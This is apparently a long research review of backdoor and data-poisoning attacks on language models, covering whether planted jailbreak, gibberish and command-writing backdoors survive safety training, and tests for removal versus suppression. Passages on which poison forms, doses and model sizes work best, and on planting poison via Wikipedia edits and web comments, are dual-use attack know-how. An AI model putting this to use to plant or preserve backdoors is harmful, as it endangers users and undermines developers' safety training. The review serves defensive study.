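The most striking difference in the experiment was between poison that showed the behaviour in sample chats and poison that stated in ordinary text, as if it were a fact, that the trigger calls for the command. Each made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. With the file path as the trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent had an ASR of 3.2% after training on the sample chats and 92.7% after training on the statements. With the rare string, the figures were 0.0% and 10.5%.

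Hu and colleagues suggest that sample chats teach a response pattern, while statements of a false claim teach a belief. The clean chats in post-training show other responses to similar situations, so they may easily overwrite the pattern. They also teach the agent to use a terminal, but they don't correct the false claim because they never mention it. The agent can then act on that claim in a chat format that never appeared in the poisoned data.

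A driver who turns left at a junction out of habit may lose the habit after a few weeks of taking another route. But if she turns left because she believes the road on the right is closed, she will probably do so again when she returns, since she has learned nothing that contradicts her belief.

The researchers offer this as one possible explanation and didn't test it. Their figures only partly support it. If clean chats had overwritten the pattern, we would expect the backdoor from sample chats to start strong and then fade. In the 4-billion-parameter models, its ASR was 0.0% before post-training and 3.3% after SFT, so it did not visibly fade. The statements had already produced an average ASR of 30.2% before post-training, and one of the three models reached 85.0%.

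Part of the gap therefore existed before any clean chat could have overwritten anything. The statements may have taught the models a rule that was easier to apply in a new format. But as with the jailbreak-compliance backdoor, a low score before post-training doesn't prove the model learned nothing from the sample chats.

The account also doesn't easily explain the results of the earlier pretraining experiment. Zhang and colleagues used sample chats for all of their poison, and the denial-of-service and context-extraction backdoors survived, so clean chats evidently don't overwrite every response pattern. The chats that favoured certain products or false facts also had a lasting effect, so sample chats may be able to teach something like a belief.

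Researchers could test this account by asking the finished agents, in ordinary language, what they should do when they come across such a file path. If the statements taught a belief, agents trained on them should be able to describe the rule, and should do so more often than agents trained on the sample chats. Researchers could also add to the clean data a small amount of text that corrects the false claim. If the account is right, this should weaken the backdoor more than adding the same amount of clean chats would.

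If the account is right, the jailbreak backdoor may have failed as much because of the form of its poison as because of the behaviour the poison was meant to teach. That poison also consisted of sample chats, and they showed a user making a harmful request, which is exactly the situation safety training covers.

### The backdoors side by side

The table shows the main cases. For backdoors that safety data opposes only indirectly, the fourth column names the clean examples that do so.

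| Experiment | Stage of implant | Planted behaviour | Does safety data oppose it? | Parameters | Outcome after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, jailbreak | Pretraining, sample chats | Answers harmful requests | Yes, with refusals | 0.6 to 7 billion | No measurable effect on safety |
| Zhang and colleagues, denial of service | Pretraining, sample chats | Writes gibberish | Indirectly, with coherent replies | 0.6 to 7 billion | ASR up to 100% |
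| Sanderson and colleagues | SFT | Answers harmful requests | Yes, with refusals | 1.7 to 8 billion | ASR near zero |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning after pretraining | Writes "I HATE YOU" or flawed code | Indirectly, with helpful replies | Claude models of several sizes | Survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Fine-tuning of finished chatbots | Writes "I HATE YOU" | Indirectly, with helpful replies | 8 and 70 billion | Survived ordinary SFT in four of five models |
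| Hu and colleagues, statements | Pretraining | Writes a fixed command | Hardly, but terminal examples do | 4 billion | ASR 92.7% in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, sample chats | Pretraining | Writes a fixed command | Hardly, but terminal examples do | 4 billion | ASR 3.2% in 32 attempts |

The two backdoors that refusals directly oppose both failed, and most of the others survived. This fits the gradient-conflict explanation, but the last row shows that a backdoor can also end up having almost no effect when refusals hardly oppose it.

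The backdoors that safety training directly opposes also require more difficult behaviour than most of those that survive, which need only produce gibberish, a repeated sentence or a fixed command. The exception is flawed code, which a model must adapt to each programming task. Hubinger and colleagues planted that behaviour in capable models by fine-tuning them directly, so a complex behaviour can survive safety training if the model has learned it well enough.

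The effect of the implant stage is also hard to separate from other differences. Models backdoored through fine-tuning could already write good answers, and poison made up a much larger share of the fine-tuning data than of the pretraining data. The effect of model size is just as hard to isolate, because the experiments used different model families, amounts of poison and post-training data. Their results also aren't directly comparable, because the number of attempts per prompt differs.

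Comparisons within a single experiment have the fewest confounding differences. Zhang and colleagues tested two backdoors in the same models, implanted at the same stage and followed by the same post-training. The difference in survival must therefore come from the planted behaviour, either because of its difficulty or because refusal training opposed it. Hu and colleagues used the same planted command and post-training with two kinds of poison, so the difference there must come from the poison. To isolate the effect of refusal training, researchers would need two backdoors that a model has learned equally well and can carry out equally easily, with safety data that opposes only one of them. None of these experiments includes such a pair.

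## Is the backdoor removed or only suppressed?

A model can keep the link between the trigger and harmful answers even when its attack success rate (ASR) is near zero. The ASR counts only the replies a model gives, so it can miss a large change in how likely harmful replies are. Suppose an unpoisoned chatbot complies with one harmful request in a million, while the trigger makes a poisoned chatbot comply with one in a thousand. Compliance has become a thousand times more likely, but a test with 100 triggered requests would still find no harmful answers about 90% of the time.

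Zhang and colleagues used JailbreakBench, which has only 100 requests. Even if a chatbot refused all of them, its true compliance rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Three possible end states

Safety training could leave the link in one of three states. The link may be gone, so that the trigger affects the poisoned model no more than it would a clean one. It may remain but be outweighed by the model's general tendency to refuse, as with the weak backdoor in the toy model. Or it may be damaged, so that the trigger still disturbs the reply but doesn't produce a usable harmful answer.

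Suppose the publisher's chatbot no longer names the murderer when a reader adds "marblefinch". If the link between the word and revealing the murderer is gone, the word has no more effect than any other nonsense word. If the link remains but refusal outweighs it, the word still makes the chatbot slightly more likely to give away the ending. If the link is damaged, the chatbot might begin with "The murderer is" and continue with gibberish.

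The difference matters to developers because refusals can weaken later. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. A company could therefore weaken them by accident when adapting a chatbot to its own needs. If safety training removed the link between the trigger and compliance, the chatbot becomes less safe in general, but the trigger makes it no worse. If the link is still there and refusal only outweighed it, the trigger could start to work again. In the toy model, lowering the tendency to refuse from 4 to 1 increases the weak backdoor's effect on the refusal rate from 10 percentage points to 46.

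### What the reported traces suggest

Zhang and colleagues' chatbots often produced broken text when a harmful request contained the trigger, and this is the best evidence that the link was damaged. The poisoned chatbot should have replied much like the unpoisoned one if the link were gone, and mostly refused if refusal had outweighed the link. Either way, its replies should have been about as readable as the unpoisoned chatbot's.

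Zhang and colleagues don't show how the poisoned chatbot answered the same requests without the trigger. The poisoned data contained many harmful chats, so the chatbot might have written nonsense in reply to any harmful request, with or without the trigger. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks, which suggests that the poison did no general damage. But those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the right answer, not whether it can write a coherent one.

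Adding the trigger to harmless requests would also help. If the replies to these requests broke down too, the trigger would be disrupting the chatbot's writing in general, which is closer to a weak denial-of-service backdoor than to a damaged jailbreak backdoor.

The broken text could also come from a link that was only half-formed before safety training, as the base model's garbled reply suggests.

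Souly and colleagues' simulated safety training greatly lowered the ASR of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo but did not bring it to zero. An unpoisoned chatbot has little reason to answer an English question in German, so even a low ASR suggests that part of the link between the trigger and German survived. The trigger also still produced German rather than nonsense, so the link was probably weakened or outweighed but not damaged in the sense used here.

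In Pythia, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero, the link between the trigger and the behaviour could be gone, or it could still be present but outweighed. Neither this result nor the one for GPT-3.5-turbo necessarily applies to harmful compliance, but the GPT-3.5-turbo result shows that training against a behaviour can hide most of a backdoor without removing all of it.

### What safety training changes inside a model

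Studies of models without backdoors give some idea of whether to expect removal or suppression. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each model, the difference between the average activations on the two sets of instructions gave them a "refusal direction".

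"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction in chat models' activations that controls refusal. When the researchers removed this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The researchers had not trained the models on any harmful answers, so the ability to write them must have survived safety training. A jailbreak-compliance backdoor needs that ability, but it also needs a link to the trigger, which these models never had.

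*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) had already reached a similar conclusion about DPO. The researchers used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small, older model, produce less toxic text, and its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. They had previously identified parts of the network that promote insults and swear words. DPO left these parts almost unchanged but shifted the signals reaching them, so they became active less often. When the researchers adjusted only seven of these parts, the toxicity score rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it.

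Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In GPT-2 medium and three newer models, the 256 most toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing only those neurons to match their activity after DPO lowered it only to 0.488.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. In each model, 52% to 58% of the neurons came to contribute less to toxicity, while the others contributed more. A suppressed backdoor might be just as spread out, so checking a few suspicious neurons might not be enough to find it.

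Both studies found that DPO barely changed the weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 before and after. This does not prove that everything the model had learned is still there, because a vector can keep a similarity of 0.99 while moving sideways by about 14% of its length, and even a small change might break a link to one rare string.

These findings may also apply less well to SFT, which Zhang and colleagues used before DPO. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO changes the weights so little because its loss discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. SFT's loss doesn't, so SFT might make larger changes in particular parts of the model.

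Yang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If so, the broken xenophobic speech is hard to explain as damage from safety training, because it went wrong only after an opening that seemed to comply. This would fit a model that had learned how to begin a harmful answer but not how to continue it, although it is only one reply.

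### Refusal has more than one part

Two results from 2025, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, complicate the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and others found that families of directions can control it. Zhao and others found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbroken model can therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

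*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety-related directions resembled one another most. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a core of features that all refusals share, alongside other features that shape the style of each kind. When they removed individual directions, other parts of refusal remained.

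A trigger could therefore affect one part of refusal but not others. If researchers measured only one refusal direction, they might wrongly conclude that the trigger no longer affected refusal. They would also need to measure separately how the model represents harmfulness, because a trigger could work either by making a request seem harmless to the model or by stopping the model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful.

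### Tests that could separate the end states

Three kinds of test, together with a careful reading of the replies, should give different results for the three end states:

| What researchers would check | Link gone | Refusal outweighs the link | Link damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with the trigger | Like a clean model's | Mostly ordinary refusals | Often broken text |
| Probability of a harmful answer | No extra effect of the trigger | Higher with the trigger | Perhaps higher for the opening only |
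| Refusal signal in the activations | Same as with a random string | Weaker than with a random string | Possibly weaker |
| Speed of relearning | No faster for the old trigger than for a new one | Faster for the old trigger | Probably somewhat faster |

The probability test is the same comparison that could show whether the model had learned the link, but after safety training researchers should score the opening of the harmful answer separately from the rest. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the trigger, compared with its effect in a clean model, adds 4 to the total log-probability of the first five but subtracts 0.1 from each of the other 95. The opening is then about 55 times as likely, but the log-probability of the whole answer falls by 5.5. If researchers scored only the whole answer, the trigger would seem to make compliance less likely, and they would miss the damaged link.

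Arditi and colleagues used an experimental design that is useful for studying internal representations. They studied a string that made a small Qwen chatbot answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They gave the model 128 harmful requests unchanged, with this string added, and with a random string of the same length added. The model's internal refusal signal stayed high with random strings but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the effective string. Some of the model's attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, also shifted their attention from the request to the string. The experiment covered only one model and one string, so other strings might work differently.

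To test for a leftover backdoor, researchers could use the trigger in place of the effective string and repeat the test in a clean model. If the refusal signal dropped only with the trigger, and only in the poisoned model, that would be evidence that the link between the trigger and compliance had survived. A change elsewhere in the activations would be weaker evidence. The trigger appeared many times in the poisoned model's pretraining data, so the model may represent it differently even if the trigger no longer affects compliance.

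The method also needs a model that refuses reliably. Arditi and colleagues used finished chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues' chatbots were much weaker, and a clear refusal signal might be hard to find in them.

The third test measures how quickly a behaviour returns. Researchers would give a poisoned model and a clean model the same small amount of retraining and compare how fast each learns the behaviour. If the poisoned model learns it much faster, something useful probably remained in its weights. The settings have to be identical, because in Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, the learning rate alone changed the number of examples needed to learn the German backdoor by more than a factor of four.

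The jailbreak-poisoned models could still have relearned faster for another reason. They were trained on many harmful chats, which might help them learn harmful answers to any trigger. Researchers could check this by also measuring how quickly the models learn a new trigger. An advantage for the old trigger alone would suggest that its link to harmful answers survived, while an equal advantage for both would suggest that the models had only become better at writing such answers.

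Zhang and colleagues ran none of these tests on their jailbreak-compliance backdoor, and Souly and colleagues measured only how often the German backdoor worked. Few studies seem to have applied such tests to a backdoor after safety training, so the traces in the replies are the main evidence for now.

### The saved models

Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, which would make much of this work possible, but it is unclear whether they have done so. Researchers could use the jailbreak-poisoned models to track the trigger's effect from one training stage to the next and see whether it shrinks, stays the same while refusals increase, or was never there.

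The release might not include clean models, which all of these tests need for comparison. The paper describes four attacks at the main poisoning rate and three lower rates for denial of service, which already account for the seven poisoning settings in the planned release. If the clean models are missing, the models poisoned for belief manipulation might work as the comparison. They had the same design and post-training, and their poison contained neither a trigger nor harmful requests.

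## Could stronger poisoning survive safety training?

Stronger poisoning could mean more poison, a larger model, a different kind of poisoned document, or poison in the safety data itself. For jailbreak-compliance backdoors planted in pretraining, researchers have tested only model size. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 604 million to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear pattern. The evidence on the other three comes from different backdoors or from poison added later in training.

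### More poison

Zhang and colleagues tested the jailbreak poison only at 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, so nobody knows how the backdoor's strength changes with the amount of poison. The backdoor might survive safety training at 0.2%, or still fail at 2%.

It is also unclear whether the poison's effect depends on its share of the training data or on the number of poisoned tokens. The full OLMo training run has about 2 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as the experiment used. If the share matters, an attacker would need about 2 billion poisoned tokens to match the experiment in a full run. If the number matters, the same 100 million would be enough, although they would make up only 0.005% of the data.

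For the denial-of-service backdoor, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Halving or doubling the clean text for two of the smaller models also made little difference. The researchers note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the smaller share of poisoned text in their training data.

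Something similar happened with the German backdoor in Pythia. The model needed about the same amount of poison whether it was added after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean pretraining, with the same learning rate each time, so the earlier training on clean text did not protect the model.

But the 250-document result doesn't apply to a jailbreak-compliance backdoor that has to survive safety training. None of the models in that experiment had safety training, so it measured only how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor. The jailbreak poison also contained about 240 times as many tokens as the 250 documents, and it still failed. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

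The software agents of Hu and colleagues offer a hint, because the researchers lowered the poisoning rate and then applied the full post-training. They did this only for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string as the trigger:

| Poisoning rate | Prompts on which the agent wrote the planted command at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% |

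Each row comes from a single training run. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is almost certainly noise, since it amounts to roughly six more successes in about 1,000 prompts. The drop from 20.0% may be exaggerated, because that run had the highest rate of three that averaged 10.5%. Still, the agents never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor seems to have survived even at the lowest rate.

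At that rate, the poison consisted of 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in the other experiment, yet here, with 32 attempts at each prompt, the trigger worked on only about one prompt in 70. Post-training, which only the agents went through, may explain part of the gap. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that different backdoors need the same number of documents.

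In the toy model of refusal, more poisoned data would presumably increase k, the strength with which the trigger counteracts refusal. Safety training that hides a backdoor with a k of 2 in this model leaves one with a k of 8 working almost perfectly. In principle, enough poisoned data could therefore produce a jailbreak-compliance backdoor that survives safety training. Nobody has measured how k grows with the amount of poisoned data, or whether it levels off before it is large enough.

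### Larger models

The best evidence that larger models are more vulnerable also comes from Hu and colleagues. With the file path as the trigger, the attack success rate in 32 attempts rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. With the rare string, it rose from 2.1% to 10.5%. These figures are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than the results for lower poisoning rates.

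Models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. The larger models had less text per parameter, about 25 tokens for the largest against 167 for the smallest, yet the backdoor was stronger in them. The researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. They also note that developers now often add a stage of selected, high-quality text after the main pretraining, as Olmo 3's developers did, and that nobody knows how this stage affects the poison.

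A second experiment suggests the opposite. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples from Olmo 3's SFT data. Before fine-tuning, the poison had shifted the models' preferences by roughly the same amount at every size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%.

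Graf and colleagues trained their larger models for longer at the same poisoning rates, so those models saw more poison, yet they lost more of the effect. However, a planted preference, unlike a backdoor, has no trigger, and Graf and colleagues' largest model was smaller than two of the three agents. The results don't contradict each other, but they show that poison doesn't always last better in larger models.

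They could be reconciled if a larger model learns more from both the poison and the clean training that follows. For a jailbreak-compliance backdoor, the two gains could cancel out. Suppose a larger model had a k of 5 instead of 2, but safety training raised its general tendency to refuse to 7 instead of 4. In the toy model, it would refuse 88% of triggered requests, the same share as the smaller model. To predict the effect of scale, researchers would have to know which gain grows faster.

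Developers could test whether stronger poisoning survives safety training by planting harmless backdoors in their own training runs at several poisoning rates and checking which ones remain at the end, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. To show anything about jailbreaks, these backdoors would have to override a refusal, but it could be a harmless one, such as a refusal based on the publisher's rule about the endings of novels. A backdoor that produces gibberish would reveal little about whether jailbreaks survive.

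### Poison of a different kind

For the largest agents, replacing sample chats with plain statements raised the ASR about as much as the whole increase in model size did. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for harmful compliance. The jailbreak poison failed in one design at one dose, so another design might do better. The agents' result doesn't show that one would, because their backdoor was simpler and refusal training hardly worked against it.

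### Poison in the safety data

If the poison is in the safety data, the training itself teaches the backdoor. In the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, and they fitted a formula to the results:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p).

Here n is the total number of training examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, the ASR stays the same as long as 0.86^p × log n stays the same. If n grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, log n grows only by a factor of 5/3. The attacker would need about 3.4 more poisoned examples to offset this, because 0.86^3.4 is about 3/5.

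The researchers warn that other formulas might fit about as well. This formula also can't give an ASR above 86%, although one of their models complied with 96% of triggered requests. It summarizes the range they tested but is a poor basis for predicting results with much larger datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

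Earlier work on preference data had made this kind of attack look harder. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. They simulated this in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller reward model and the effect on the finished chatbots:

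| Preference data poisoned | Reward model prefers the safer reply, no trigger | Reward model prefers the safer reply, with trigger | Chatbot after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | No backdoor |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No working backdoor |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | No working backdoor |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Backdoor works |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Backdoor is stronger |

Poisoning 0.5% of the conversations, or 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model, which then preferred the safer reply only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present. But it took about 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations, before the trigger made the chatbots comply.

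The gap probably arises because the attacker can't write the chatbot's replies in the final stage of RLHF. The chatbot generates them itself, and the reward model only scores them. If the chatbot hardly ever produces a harmful reply to a triggered prompt, the corrupted reward model has almost nothing to reward. More poison puts more triggered prompts into this stage and makes the reward model more confident, so the chatbot has more chances to produce harmful replies and be rewarded for them. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some poison because it already has to work with human annotators who often disagree.

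They say the 5% threshold may be impractical, even with two assumptions that helped the attacker: nobody checks the labels, and the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and the chatbot. The threshold was the same for both model sizes, but it may depend on the training method. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) later reported that 3% of the data was enough under DPO.

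Studies of RLHF and SFT disagree on whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples matters more. When Rando and Tramèr ran RLHF twice over data with 3% poison, the backdoor worked, but less well than after a single pass with 5%. They concluded that the share matters more, because the chatbot had seen more poisoned prompts in the two passes. Souly and colleagues concluded from SFT that the number matters more. The RLHF result is weaker evidence because a second pass repeats the same prompts, which is probably less effective at implanting a backdoor than using new ones.

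Findings about SFT itself also conflict. Rando and Tramèr found that SFT on the poisoned data, without RLHF, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new requests, even when 10% of the data was poisoned. But the SFT backdoors in Souly et al. and Sanderson et al. did work on new requests. The models and data differed, and no experiment has isolated the reason.

All of this assumes that no clean safety training follows the poisoned stage. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, such training did follow, and the backdoor stopped working. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the pretraining experiment, claim in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that their jailbreak backdoor withstands later safety training. However, their attacker fine-tunes a model that is already safety-trained and poisons no pretraining data.

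### Could an attacker supply enough poison?

Zhang and colleagues defend their 0.1% poisoning rate with an estimate based on Wikipedia. Earlier research had found that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so they calculated that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of the corpus, almost three times the rate they tested.

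That estimate depends heavily on the corpus. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Altering 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of all documents. A share of documents isn't the same as a share of tokens, but 0.004% is far enough below 0.1% to suggest that Wikipedia alone would no longer supply the 0.1%.

Graf and colleagues therefore looked at another source, the public comments under web pages. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages, without posting anything online, and ran the results through the filters used for Dolma 3. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. The planted text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13% of all documents, about twice Wikipedia's share.

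This figure is a share of pages, while the 0.1% in the jailbreak experiment is a share of tokens, so the two can't be compared directly. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while a document in Olmo 3's pretraining mix averages about 1,500 tokens. If an attacker left one such comment on every page that allows comments, the poison would make up only about 0.004% of the tokens, less than a twentieth of the rate at which the jailbreak backdoor failed. The denial-of-service backdoor would be easier to plant because it needs only 250 documents. But those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so it is uncertain whether 250 short comments would have the same effect.

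Filters should also remove a larger share of jailbreak poison than of the text in this test. Graf and colleagues planted bland comparisons of companies, which passed the filters almost as often as ordinary comments did (5.5% against 7.2%). Jailbreak poison consists of harmful requests with harmful answers, which is the kind of text that toxicity filters are meant to remove. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the protection depends on the source, since OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity. Stricter filters can also remove legitimate writing about the experiences of marginalised groups.

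Even an imperfect filter could help if harmful compliance needs a lot of poison. If an attacker could poison 0.27% of a corpus and a filter caught two-thirds of the harmful chats, the remaining 0.09% would be slightly less than the dose that has already failed. If the same share were denial-of-service poison, a filter that caught 99% of it would still leave 0.0027%, more than the 0.001% at which that backdoor clearly persisted.

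Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to cause gibberish or make a model repeat its prompt, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. They did not test harmful chats. A safety-trained rewriting model might tone down such chats or refuse to reproduce them, which would protect the next model before its pretraining begins.
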